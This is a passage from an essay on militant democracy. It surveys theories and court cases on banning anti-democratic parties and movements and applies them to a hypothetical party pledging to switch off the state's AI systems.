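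The American political theorist Alexander Kirshner is more protective of anti-democrats. In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), he starts from the premise that everyone has a right to take part in politics, including people who would deny it to others. As Nitzschner explains, Kirshner would let the state step in once political actors interfere with other people's participation, and only to restore it. A party that calls elections a waste of time would stay legal, but the state could act against one whose members beat up rival canvassers. Kirshner also insists that every ban, even on a tiny group, does some harm to democracy.

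The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller sees an important difference between banning a party and taking away all of a person's political rights, as the philosopher Kjartan Koch Mikalsen explains in *Democratic Self-Defense* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA. After a party ban, the former members can still vote, speak and join another party. If the state strips them of those rights, it comes close to damaging democracy as the anti-democrats would. Müller also asks, in *Protecting Popular Self-Government from the People?* (2016), who should make these decisions, and the theories are of little use without a good answer.

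Even the narrow theories favour existing institutions. Nitzschner argues that once a country treats its present arrangements as the essence of democracy, supporters of radical change start to look like enemies of democracy. For example, a party might want to replace elections with assemblies of citizens chosen by lot because its members believe this would be more democratic. Rijpkema's theory could still allow a ban because the party opposes voting.

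### The case against the doctrine

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman are among the few contemporary theorists who side with Kelsen. Their 2017 article, "What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?", which Baume and Ragazzoni discuss at length, argues that people who govern themselves have to accept some political risk, and that the remedy should not be more dangerous than the threat. It also warns that whoever holds the power to exclude can keep adding political rivals to the list of enemies.

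Their most original argument is that the choice of an enemy is always partly arbitrary. A democracy could vote on who its enemies are, but somebody would first have to decide whether the suspected enemies may take part. They could block the decision if allowed to vote, and barring them would mean that somebody had already excluded them without a vote.

Baume and Ragazzoni reply that democratic procedures can draw such lines, and cite a February 2020 referendum in which Swiss voters extended an anti-racism law to cover sexual orientation. This only partly answers the objection, because the Swiss limited what people may say but didn't exclude anyone from voting on the limit or on repealing it later.

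A narrow rule published in advance is a better answer. If a court may ask only whether a party threatens elections, competition or free speech, officials have less room to pick their enemies. They still have some, because the court has to predict what the party would do in power, and a party that expects a ban will hide its intentions, as Henlein's did. Pankakoski (2025) notes in *Battle, competition, and game* that it is hard to say when such a party turns from a legitimate rival into a threat.

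Pankakoski blames some of this difficulty on the language of war. Theorists describe ordinary politics as a competition, but they call a party an enemy as soon as they suspect it. He prefers to compare the state to a market regulator, which leaves competitors alone unless one tries to set up a monopoly. The comparison is helpful here because a party that wants to scrap a government AI system is offering voters a policy, and it will have to offer them another at the next election.

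In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, Malkopoulou and Norman (2018) accuse militant democracy of elitism, because it protects democracy by excluding some of the people. There is good evidence for this in Loewenstein, who wrote that liberal democracy was suitable, in the end, only for "the political aristocrats among the nations". They also find Kelsen's alternative too detached from social realities. They prefer a social model, which Mikalsen describes as using redistribution and social security to reduce the appeal of authoritarian parties.

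In *Against Militant Democracy*, Kouroutakis (2025) argues that bans restrict the supply of anti-democratic parties but do nothing about the demand for them. Mikalsen worries that a ban would strengthen movements that already claim a corrupt elite is ignoring the people. The evidence on this is mixed. Rijpkema cites the political scientist Tim Bale, who found that the successors to banned parties in Turkey and Belgium were less anti-democratic than the parties they replaced. Turkey now supports that finding less clearly, because Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former member of the banned Refah party, has since concentrated power in his own hands as president.

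The social model also has weaknesses. Redistribution works slowly, so it would do little to stop a party two months from a majority. Some critics also find it condescending to treat people's political opinions as a symptom of their poverty. Mikalsen replies that everyone can be swayed irrationally, and that a government may pay attention to the causes of political opinions without denying that its citizens can reason. But a minister who offers cheaper electricity to people living near a data centre should treat it as a concession in a negotiation, because the residents may be right about their bills.

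### Three claims about AI

Suppose a government wants to ban a peaceful party that campaigns to remove AI from all public administration. Ministers could claim that the AI systems are useful to a democracy, that elections or courts can't function without them, or that the party also rejects democracy. If the claim were true, each theorist would respond roughly as follows.

| Theorist | The systems are useful | Elections or courts need them | The party also rejects democracy |
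|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein | Probably no ban | A ban is possible | Ban it early |
| Kelsen | No ban | No ban | No ban unless it uses force |
| Popper | No ban | No ban while it is willing to argue | Suppress it if it turns from argument to violence |
| Rawls | No ban | Only if liberty is really in danger | Only if liberty is really in danger |
| Kirshner | No ban | Only if it stops others taking part | Only if it stops others taking part |
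| Rijpkema | No ban | Only if it would leave the country without free elections | Ban it once the danger exceeds the cost |
| Müller | No ban | No ban unless it aims to end democracy | A ban is possible, but members keep their rights |
| Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Malkopoulou and Norman | No ban | No ban | Social policy instead of a ban |

The table applies the theories to a case that the theorists did not discuss, so some entries are debatable. Those in the first column are the least debatable. Rawls, for example, allowed limits on basic liberties only to protect liberty itself, so cheaper administration or faster benefit payments would not justify them.

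Even Loewenstein probably would not have accepted a system's usefulness to the state as a reason to restrict opposition to it. In December 1936 the Swiss government proposed a law that would have punished reasoned criticism of the army as well as subversive movements. Loewenstein wanted Switzerland to have stronger laws against subversion, but he thought this one went far beyond protecting the lawful government. The same reasoning would protect criticism of the software an army uses.

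A government could reply that a country without AI weapons might lose a war, and its democracy with it. This is the strongest version of the claim, but voters have faced similar choices before. Mogens Glistrup, the founder of the Danish Progress Party, proposed replacing the armed forces with an answering machine that said "We surrender" in Russian. Denmark was a NATO member in the middle of the Cold War, but it still let people vote for his party, which came second in the 1973 general election.

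The claim about elections is more serious, because all the narrower theories would protect voting. Someone who disables the electoral register on polling day stops other people from taking part. Both Kirshner and Rijpkema would let the state act against that person, although the criminal law already allows this. A campaign to replace the system is different, because its members may care more about elections than the officials who bought the system do.

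By 2006 most Dutch voters used voting computers, and a group called "We don't trust voting computers" showed on television that it could tamper with them. The government withdrew its approval of the machines, and in 2008 it decided to return to paper ballots. Officials could have argued instead that elections depended on the machines and that anyone who opposed them was attacking democracy. But the campaign had improved the elections by getting rid of the machines they relied on.

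A harder case is a party that promises to switch off the electoral register the night before a vote, with nothing to replace it. Rijpkema might allow a ban if the party seemed likely to win and would leave the country unable to vote. But a court could protect the election without banning anyone by ordering the government to keep the register running until a replacement was ready.

Courts are a weaker example than elections, at least on Rijpkema's account, because they are not among his three principles. Courts would count only when they protect voting, competition or free speech, for instance by hearing an election dispute, so an AI system that schedules divorce hearings would not qualify.

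If a party that opposes AI also rejects democracy, its position on AI is irrelevant to the case for banning it. A good test is whether the state would ban the same party if it supported AI. If the state follows Rijpkema's advice to ban the party but not its issues, another party could immediately take up the campaign against AI.

Ministers might treat hostility to AI as evidence of hostility to democracy, or judge a whole movement by a few of its members. Many of the laws Loewenstein admired allowed guilt by association, even without proof that a member knew of the group's aims. Some people may believe that AI is too dangerous to leave to voters and want an emergency government to ban it. They reject democracy, but a campaigner who asks parliament for the same ban does not.

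Supporters of AI can also reject democracy. A party that wanted to hand lawmaking permanently to an AI system would be a clearer target for Rijpkema's theory than one that wanted to switch such a system off. Some scholars have already extended militant democracy to technology, but for a different purpose. I-CONnect's *The State of Militant Democracy* considers whether the concept could justify regulating social media platforms. In that debate, the technology is a possible danger to democracy rather than something people want the state to protect from critics.

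### Opposition as self-correction

Rijpkema's theory can also support protecting opponents of AI. In this theory, democracy is valuable because people can undo their mistakes, and reliance on AI makes some mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the welfare agency dismisses 2,000 caseworkers a year for four years. If campaigners persuade parliament to drop the system after the first year, the agency has to replace 2,000 people. If they succeed only after the fourth year, it has to replace 8,000, and some of the people who knew the job will have retired.

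Reliance can weaken all three things that self-correction depends on. Voters can't easily judge a policy if nobody can explain why the system refused a claim. Opposition parties have less to offer if every alternative would mean months of late payments. And if the state restricts critics because the system has become vital, fewer people will speak up about its errors.

Opponents can slow all of this down. They collect complaints, keep alternatives in public view and give dissatisfied voters someone to support. The Arkansas campaign against the home-care algorithm was this kind of self-correction, so Rijpkema's theory would support protecting it.

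Governments are most tempted to restrict opposition to an AI system once removing the system has become dangerous, although opposition is most useful earlier, while the system is still easy to remove. By the time removal is dangerous, the critics may be the only people still working on a way for the state to stop relying on the system.

This argument has limits, because democracies often make decisions that are hard to undo, such as building motorways or joining the euro, and still hold elections afterwards. Such decisions don't end democracy, so Rijpkema's theory wouldn't justify banning a party for wanting more AI. But if a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove, for example by tracking and arresting everyone who organised against it, people who opposed that system would be defending democracy in Rijpkema's strict sense. Militant democracy would be of little help to them,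 though, because that government would probably control the power to ban parties.

The opponents may also be wrong. If a country gives up AI and its engineers move abroad, reversing the decision could take many years. Self-correction gives both sides the right to make their case and to try again after they lose.

Militant democracy gives nobody the right to sabotage. A cell that burns down a data centre takes the decision away from voters, who can't remove the cell at the next election. An afternoon's blockade can draw voters' attention to an objection they hadn't considered, but if the protesters stay until the operator gives in, the voters have had no say.

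## Party bans before constitutional courts

Theorists of militant democracy disagree about when a state may ban a party, but judges have had to decide it in real cases. Germany has the most detailed rules. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), its Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has banned only two parties in its 75 years, both in the 1950s.

### How Germany decides

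Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or the behaviour of its supporters show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the existence of the country. Only the Constitutional Court can make that finding. Until it does, officials may watch and criticise the party, but they must let it campaign and stand for election.

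The Bundestag (the elected parliament), the Bundesrat (where the 16 state governments vote) and the federal government can each apply for a ban. A state government can apply on its own only against a party that operates solely in that state. Eight judges hear the case, and at least six must vote against the party to ban it. A banned party loses its seats in parliament and usually its property, and anyone who keeps it going can face up to five years in prison.

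### The bans of 1952 and 1956

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in 1949. One of its leaders, Otto Ernst Remer, had helped to crush the plot against Hitler in July 1944. The party won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951. The federal government applied for a ban that November, and the Federal Constitutional Court granted it in October 1952. In its ruling, the court defined the free democratic basic order as the opposite of tyranny and listed its features, including human rights, independent courts, and several parties with an equal chance of winning.

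The government applied for a ban on the Communist Party in the same month. This time the judges took almost five years, and the party's share of the national vote had fallen to 2.2 percent by 1953. In August 1956 they ruled that believing in Marxism, or merely rejecting the constitution, was not enough for a ban. A party had to take an actively aggressive stance and want to bring down the constitutional order, even if it had no prospect of doing so in the foreseeable future.

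When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it did not consider how likely the party was to succeed. That reasoning made weak parties easy to ban. In the United States, Judge Learned Hand had at least discounted the gravity of a danger by its improbability.

### The two cases against the NPD

In 2001 all three federal bodies applied to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party. The case collapsed in March 2003, chiefly because the domestic intelligence agencies had informants high up in the party (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*). About 30 of the 200 or so people on its national and state boards had been working for the state. The court could not easily tell what the party believed from what paid informants had said on its behalf. Three of the seven judges then sitting thought this was fatal to the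 case, which was enough to end it because any ruling against the party needed six votes.

The Bundesrat tried again in 2013, after assuring the court that the informants had stopped working at that level. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describes a party ban as "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". The judges narrowed the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and found that the NPD was working systematically against these principles. According to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community".

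In 2017, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the NPD aimed to overthrow the democratic order but refused to ban it. Schuldt's *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* describes the party as anti-constitutional without being unconstitutional. The judges abandoned the court's 1956 rule that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success. They now required specific, weighty evidence that it might succeed, which they called "potentiality". The NPD had won 1.3 percent in the previous federal election and no longer sat in any state parliament. The judges also considered whether it had frightened people out of politics in some towns, but they found only isolated incidents.

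Molier and Rijpkema (2018), in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, treat potentiality as the start of a new approach. This criterion spares parties that threaten nobody, but it leaves the court little time to act. A small party is too weak to ban, and by the time it is strong enough, a ban would deprive millions of people of the party they voted for.

Parliament responded in 2017 by creating a milder penalty. The court may now exclude a party from public funding if the party is directed against the free democratic basic order, even if it has no chance of achieving its aims. In January 2024 the court used this power for the first time, excluding the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from funding for six years. The party can still stand for election, and it already polled too few votes to qualify for direct subsidies, so its main loss was the tax relief on its donations.

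### The Alternative for Germany

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) clearly meets the potentiality requirement. It came second in the 2025 federal election with 20.8 percent of the vote. On 8 December 2026 its candidate Ulrich Siegmund became premier of Saxony-Anhalt, the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *AfD party's Ulrich Siegmund to lead Germany's Saxony-Anhalt state in landmark victory*.

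The legal dispute is therefore about the AfD's aims. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as "confirmed" right-wing extremist, saying that it disregards human dignity. The AfD sued. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's urgent application against the label, and the main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The Constitutional Court would weigh the evidence itself whatever the Cologne court decides, but many Christian Democrats want to wait for the Cologne ruling.

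A ban on the AfD has gained supporters. At least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter asking for immediate proceedings, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, proposed a narrower case against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focused on four eastern state branches (Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* has a timeline). The law allows this because the court can limit a ban to an organisationally separate part of a party.

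Other politicians doubt that a ban would work. Chancellor Friedrich Merz considers the hurdles very high, though he has not ruled out a case against the ethnic-nationalist wing. Markus Söder, the Bavarian premier, fears making the party a martyr. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks a ban has no chance and considers it unwise to seek one, according to ntv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026). In a May 2026 poll that Correctiv cites, 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

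None of the three federal bodies has applied for a ban on the AfD yet. In September the Bundesrat had no majority for an application, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Cem Özdemir kämpft für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*. By 8 December ten of the 16 states wanted an open-ended examination of a ban (Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*, 2026), and the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had asked for a systematic one (Gaugele, *AfD-Regierungschef?*). The second NPD case took just over three years, so even an application early in 2027 might not produce a ruling until 2030, after the next federal election.

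Officials have meanwhile prepared for AfD ministers without banning the party. The Bundestag has passed a reform that lets the intelligence services limit their cooperation with a state if sharing information would seriously harm vital security interests. The conference of interior ministers no longer requires unanimity, so 13 of the 16 states can now outvote one that blocks everything. Measures like these protect particular secrets and decisions while still letting people vote for the party.

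### What the European Court requires

Parties banned in Europe can appeal to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Its first important ruling on a party ban was *United Communist Party of Turkey* (1998). Turkey's constitutional court had dissolved that party in 1991, before it had done much, partly because its name contained the word "communist". The Strasbourg judges unanimously found that the ban violated freedom of association. They held that only convincing and compelling reasons could justify banning a party, and that governments have little discretion in doing so.

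In *Refah Partisi* (2003), by contrast, the European Court's Grand Chamber unanimously upheld a ban. Refah was an Islamist party that won about 22 percent of the vote in Turkey's 1995 election and led a coalition government until 1997. The Turkish court dissolved it in 1998. The Grand Chamber held that a party may campaign even for a new constitution if its methods are lawful and democratic and the change it proposes is compatible with democratic principles. When a state claims that a party fails these conditions, the judges ask three questions.

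1. Is there plausible evidence that the danger to democracy is sufficiently imminent?
2. Can the court fairly attribute the leaders' and members' words and acts to the party as a whole?
3. Do those words and acts add up to a clear picture of a society that would not be democratic?

Refah's leaders had called for Islamic law and for separate legal systems for different religions, and some had not ruled out using force. None of this was in the party's programme. The Grand Chamber accepted that a party might conceal its aims, and that a state needn't wait until the party has begun to carry them out. This reasoning is sensible when a party lies about its aims, but it also lets a court attribute a programme to a party on the basis of scattered speeches.

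Spain's Supreme Court dissolved Batasuna, a Basque separatist party, in 2003 because it supported ETA, an armed group that killed more than 800 people. In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban without objecting to the goal of Basque independence. It also accepted that a party's silence can count against it. Batasuna had persistently refused to condemn ETA's attacks, and the court treated this, together with much other evidence, as tacit support.

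The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, adopted stricter guidelines in 1999. They allow a ban only if a party advocates violence or uses it to overthrow the democratic order. Peaceful campaigning for a different constitution is not grounds for a ban, and a party is not responsible for what members do without its authority. A government should also try milder measures first and leave the decision to a court. The guidelines are not binding, and both Germany's rules and *Refah* allow bans that the guidelines would rule out.

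### South Korea's Unified Progressive Party

South Korea's case is unusual because it involved talk of attacking infrastructure. In May 2013 about 130 people attended a meeting in Seoul led by Lee Seok-ki, a member of parliament for the left-wing Unified Progressive Party. According to recordings that prosecutors obtained, some attendees discussed attacking targets including railways, an oil depot and telephone exchanges if war broke out with North Korea. The party had won 10.3 percent of the party-list vote the year before.

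That November, the government asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party. Under the South Korean constitution, the court may dissolve a party if at least six of its nine judges agree that the party's aims or activities are contrary to the basic democratic order. The court also required that the party pose a concrete danger and that dissolution be proportionate. In December 2014 it dissolved the party by eight votes to one and removed its five remaining members of parliament, although no statute provided for their removal. The majority thought that the published platform hid the party's real aim of North Korean-style socialism, by force if necessary. It inferred this largely from the history and beliefs of the group around Lee, which it said controlled the party.

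Justice Kim Yi-su dissented alone. He thought the meeting was the work of one faction and that the statements made there did not show what tens of thousands of ordinary members wanted. He considered the platform itself compatible with democracy and thought the criminal courts could deal with anyone who had planned violence.

The criminal courts were still dealing with it. In January 2015, a month after the Constitutional Court dissolved the party, the Supreme Court upheld a nine-year sentence against Lee for inciting rebellion but agreed with an appeal court that prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. Kim had the better argument, even though talk of blowing up an oil depot is alarming and South Korea is still technically at war with the North. The police could arrest the people who had talked about sabotage without the court dissolving a party that also belonged to members who had not.

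### Australia's attempt to ban the Communist Party

Australia's Parliament justified banning the Communist Party by citing a danger to vital industries. Communists led several important unions, and a coal strike in 1949 had caused severe power shortages until the Labor government sent soldiers to dig coal. Robert Menzies won the election that December after promising to ban the party, and Parliament passed the Communist Party Dissolution Act in October 1950.

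The act began with nine recitals (statements of fact or purpose). In these, Parliament stated that the party aimed to overthrow the system of government and that its members used strikes to disrupt industries vital to the country's defence, including coal mining, steel, engineering, building, transport and power. Parliament then declared that a ban was necessary for Australia's security.

The rest of the act followed from those statements. It dissolved the party immediately and forfeited its property, without a trial. The government could also ban affiliated groups and declare individuals to be communists who were a risk to security. Anyone it declared a risk could not work for the federal government or hold office in a union in a vital industry. They could go to court to argue that they were not communists, but they had the burden of proof, and they could not challenge the finding that they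 were dangerous.

The party and several unions sued at once. H. V. Evatt, a Labor politician and former High Court judge, appeared for the dockworkers' union. Australia has no bill of rights, so the case depended on whether the federal Parliament had the power to pass the act. The government relied mainly on Parliament's power to make laws for defence.

In *Australian Communist Party v Commonwealth*, decided in March 1951, the High Court struck down the whole act by six votes to one. The judges objected that Parliament had declared the facts on which its own power depended and had left no court able to check them. By analogy, Justice Wilfred Fullagar wrote that a power to make laws about lighthouses does not extend to "anything which is, in the opinion of the law-maker, a lighthouse". The judges did not rule that the party was harmless.

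Parliament could have made it a crime to sabotage a power station or to call a strike in order to weaken the country's defences, because a court could then have decided whether a particular person had done so. The act instead declared the party guilty in advance. Justice Owen Dixon added that those who overthrew democracies had often already held executive power in them.

Chief Justice John Latham dissented. He thought that ministers and Parliament had to judge threats to the nation's existence because they had the secret information and answered to voters, while judges lacked the evidence and expertise. This argument is reasonable for intelligence reports from abroad, but weaker for strikes in the coal industry, where tonnages, dates and union votes were largely public.

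The ruling has limits as a precedent. The judges accepted that the defence power grows in a major war, and the government had banned the same party between 1940 and 1942. They did not think that sending troops to Korea put Australia in a comparable position. The ruling also depends on a constitution that limits what Parliament can do. In Britain, judges could declare such an act incompatible with human rights, but they couldn't strike it down.

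Menzies then asked voters to change the constitution so that Parliament could pass the ban. Early polls showed a large majority in favour. Evatt, who had become leader of the Labor Party, campaigned against it. On 22 September 1951, 49.4 percent voted yes. A constitutional change needs a majority nationally and in at least four of the six states, and the yes vote won only three states. The Communist Party stayed legal until it dissolved itself in 1991.

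### A party that would switch off the state's AI

Suppose a party in Germany wins 12 percent of the vote, or about six million votes, after pledging that within a year of taking office it would switch off every AI system the state uses. Its members are peaceful. The government says that benefits, hospitals and air defence would suffer, and applies for a ban.

The party's 12 percent might be enough for potentiality, since a party that size could enter a coalition. But the court would first ask what the party was trying to abolish. Human dignity, democracy and the rule of law all existed before AI, so a pledge to remove AI does not attack any of them. The party also does not meet the 1956 test for a ban because, however aggressively it may oppose AI, it isn't trying to bring down the constitutional order.

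Government lawyers would have two better arguments. The first is that switching off air defence endangers the country's existence, which is a separate ground in Article 21. But German lawyers usually take this to mean the country's territory and independence, and a party that wants weaker defences is not trying to surrender either. The second is that human dignity requires the state to keep its poorest citizens fed, and some would go hungry if their payments stopped. The court could prevent that by ordering the government to keep paying by whatever means. The answer would change if the party promised to switch the systems off even if parliament and the courts forbade it, because it would then be attacking the rule of law.

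The party would meet both of *Refah*'s conditions at the European Court of Human Rights, since it uses elections and wants a change that leaves democracy intact. It would be safe under the Venice Commission's guidelines for the same reason. South Korea's approach would be riskier for the party. If several of its leaders had once praised a foreign rival that would gain from the switch-off, a court there could decide that the pledge concealed a plan to help that rival.

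Australia's Parliament might pass an act reciting that AI is vital to defence and that a party opposed to AI threatens it. In peacetime the act would probably fail for the same reason as the Communist Party Dissolution Act 1950, which the High Court struck down because Parliament could not give itself power by reciting the facts on which that power depended. The act would be more likely to survive in a war that depended heavily on AI.

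Suppose six of the party's 40,000 members burn transformers at two data centres. If the leaders expel them and help the police, the party should survive almost everywhere. The German court attributes an ordinary member's crime to a party only if the crime is connected with the party's politics and the party approved or tolerated it. The result is much the same under Strasbourg's second question. Only the South Korean majority's reasoning leaves some doubt, because those judges treated one faction's meeting as evidence about the whole party.

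Suppose instead that the leaders call the six arsonists heroes, put two of them on the party's list for parliament and refuse to condemn the next fire. The party would start to resemble Batasuna, but two fires in which nobody died are much weaker evidence than ETA's decades of killing. The Strasbourg judges would probably expect the state to prosecute the leaders for any crimes they had committed, and to explain why this wasn't enough, before dissolving a party with six million voters.

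If a party's leaders chose the targets for arson and paid for the petrol, a ban would be much easier to defend, though it would rest on the arson and not on the party's pledge. In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court counted the state's monopoly on physical force as part of the rule of law, so a party that organises arson to get what it can't win by voting is attacking the free democratic basic order. The government would still need evidence that the campaign might succeed.

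### What bans have achieved

The ban on the Socialist Reich Party appears to have worked, though other factors may also explain why the far right stayed weak. The party's closest rival, the German Reich Party, won only 1.1 percent in 1953, and no far-right party entered the Bundestag after that until the AfD did in 2017. But West Germany's economy was also growing very fast, and many former Nazis joined respectable parties.

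The Communist ban achieved less and did more harm. The party was already tiny, and communists founded a legal successor in 1968, which won 0.3 percent of the vote in 1972. Australia's Communist Party also shrank, without a ban. West German prosecutors pursued people who had kept up party work or joined groups the prosecutors considered fronts. The legal scholar Alexander von Brünneck estimated that prosecutors opened about 125,000 investigations of communists between 1951 and 1968 and won 6,000 to 7,000 convictions. Some of these cases predated the ban and were brought under a 1951 law. In 1961 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not punish people for having supported the party while it was still legal.

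Only about one investigation in 20 ended in a conviction, so well over 100,000 ended without one. A ban on the imaginary party opposed to AI would expose 40,000 members to the same risk of being investigated if they kept meeting.

Spain's experience is the best evidence that a ban can separate a political cause from violence. ETA went on killing until 2010, seven years after the courts dissolved Batasuna, but it ended its armed campaign in 2011 and disbanded in 2018. Batasuna's successor, Sortu, rejected violence in its statutes, and Spain's Constitutional Court allowed it to register in 2012. Sortu's coalition, EH Bildu, won about 32 percent in the Basque regional election of 2024, compared with 10 percent for Batasuna's alliance in 2001. Supporters of the ban argue that it forced Basque separatists to choose between violence and elections. But by 2011 arrests by French and Spanish police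 had also crippled ETA, and many of its sympathisers were tired of it, so nobody can say how much the ban contributed.

In 2004, a Belgian court convicted three organisations attached to the far-right Vlaams Blok of inciting discrimination. The party dissolved itself and started again as Vlaams Belang with a softer programme. Its share of the vote for the Flemish parliament was 24 percent in 2004, 6 percent in 2014 and 23 percent in 2024. Tim Bale concluded in a 2007 study of Belgium, Spain and Turkey that bans do not always backfire. That still seems right, but Belgium's later elections suggest he wrote too early to judge how long the effect on votes would last.

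There have been too few party bans to show statistically whether they work, and governments tend to ban parties that are either very weak or tied to violence, which makes them hard to compare with other parties. Successful bans mostly changed the methods a movement was willing to use. Basque separatists gave up violence but kept the goal of independence, which they were entitled to pursue. A government that banned a party to keep its AI systems running would need voters to give up the goal of shutting those systems down.

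## Bans on movements that are not parties

Most people who organise against data centres do so through campaigns and local groups rather than parties, and governments can ban such groups far more easily. In Germany, only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, but an interior minister can ban any other association whose activities break the criminal law or attack the constitutional order. A court reviews the ban afterwards if the association sues. In July 2024 the federal minister banned the company behind *Compact*, a far-right magazine. The Federal Administrative Court largely suspended the ban a month later and overturned it in June 2025.

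Parties get more protection than movements because voters use them to replace a government, and a minister who could ban parties could ban her own challengers. Movements also have looser membership than parties, which keep registers and elect officers. A movement may have only a name, a logo and some social media accounts, and anyone who joins a march can claim to belong. Officials therefore struggle to say who speaks for a movement, and a ban can reach supporters who did nothing unlawful.

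### Les Soulèvements de la Terre

Les Soulèvements de la Terre ("Earth Uprisings") is a French environmental movement that began in 2021. It campaigned against large irrigation reservoirs, polluting factories and intensive farming, and called for the "disarmament" of such sites, which meant damaging them until they no longer worked. Protests against a reservoir at Sainte-Soline in October 2022 and March 2023 turned into fights that injured several dozen police officers.

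Since 2021, French ministers have been able to dissolve a group that incites violence against people or property. They used this power to dissolve Les Soulèvements by decree on 21 June 2023. The movement challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Seven weeks later, three of its judges suspended the decree because they seriously doubted that the movement had incited violence, according to the Conseil d'État's *Le Conseil d’État suspend en référé la dissolution des Soulèvements* (2023).

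In its full ruling of 9 November 2023, *Les Soulèvements de la Terre et autres*, the Conseil d'État did not hold the movement responsible for the fighting at Sainte-Soline just because some of the people who fought may have claimed to belong to it. The judges found that the movement had shared videos of clashes with the police rather indulgently, but had not claimed responsibility for the violence, praised it or justified it.

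The government won on the question of violence against property. The movement had urged people to damage reservoirs and construction machinery and to tear up crops, and it had publicly justified the damage afterwards. Its lawyers said these appeals were symbolic and part of a debate of public interest, but the judges replied that they were still provocation to such violence.

The government still lost, because a dissolution must also be suitable, necessary and proportionate to the disorder that the group might cause. The judges considered the reach of the provocations, and especially their real effects, and decided that the damage did not justify a ban. They explained this in one sentence and set no threshold, so neither ministers nor campaigners can tell how much damage would justify one.

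The same court upheld three other dissolutions that day (Conseil d'État, *Soulèvements de la Terre, GALE, Alvarium, CRI*, 2023). GALE, an anti-fascist group in Lyon, had approved of serious violence against far-right activists and left calls for more violence on its pages. Alvarium, a far-right group, had published material justifying hatred of immigrants. The Coordination contre le racisme et l'islamophobie (CRI) had accused the state and the media of systematic hostility to Muslims, and its posts attracted antisemitic comments that it neither contradicted nor deleted. The judges upheld the last two bans under a separate rule against inciting discrimination, hatred or violence towards people because of their origins or identity.

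Violence or hatred against people seems to explain most of the difference between these results. But the CRI decision is uncomfortable, because the association was banned partly over comments that strangers wrote. Under the ruling, a group is itself guilty of provocation if it could moderate explicit calls to violence and doesn't. A volunteer who runs a campaign's page would therefore be wise to delete any comment urging people to burn a data centre.

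The dissolution of Les Soulèvements gave the intelligence services grounds to watch for attempts to revive the movement. Les Soulèvements won the annulment of the decree in court, but the judges held that this did not by itself oblige the services to destroy the information they had collected.

### Palestine Action

Britain's Palestine Action attacked the premises of arms manufacturers and other companies, mainly Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence firm. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, decided to ban the group on 20 June 2025, the day activists broke into an air force base and damaged two military planes with spray paint. Officials had been advising her on a ban since March. The order also named two other organisations. Both houses of Parliament approved it within four days of receiving it, and it took effect on 5 July (ObiterJ, 2026, *Palestine Action ~ judicial review*).

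Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary may proscribe an organisation if she believes that it commits, prepares, promotes or encourages terrorism. The High Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) sets out the parts of the definition that mattered in this case:

- People must act, or threaten to act, for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.
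- They must intend to influence the government or intimidate the public.
- The action must involve serious violence against a person or "serious damage to property".

The act also covers actions that endanger life or public safety, and actions designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. Someone who sabotages a data centre to change government policy could therefore meet the definition in two ways without hurting anyone.

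Once a group is on the list, it is a crime to belong to it or invite support for it. It is also a crime to express an opinion that supports the group while reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it. DW reports that the maximum sentence for membership or support is 14 years. Displaying a sign that suggests support can bring six months in prison.

Police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for Palestine Action between July 2025 and June 2026. According to *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026), that is over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the attacks of 11 September 2001. By November the total had passed 4,000. Many of those arrested had sat in public with a handwritten sign. Tobin adds that shops in Britain can no longer sell Sally Rooney's novels because she planned to give royalties to the group.

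The group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, asked the High Court to review the ban. The government argued that she should first apply to have the group taken off the list, but in October 2025 the Court of Appeal held that such an application was not an adequate substitute for judicial review (LexisNexis' *Alternative remedy rejected* (2025)).

On 13 February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful. The judges had no sympathy for Palestine Action's methods and rejected the claim that it practised civil disobedience. But they found that only a very small number of its activities amounted to terrorism, and that prosecutors could deal with those and its other crimes under the general law. They concluded that the terrorism had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" to justify a ban. But they left the ban in force while the government appealed, so supporters still risked arrest.

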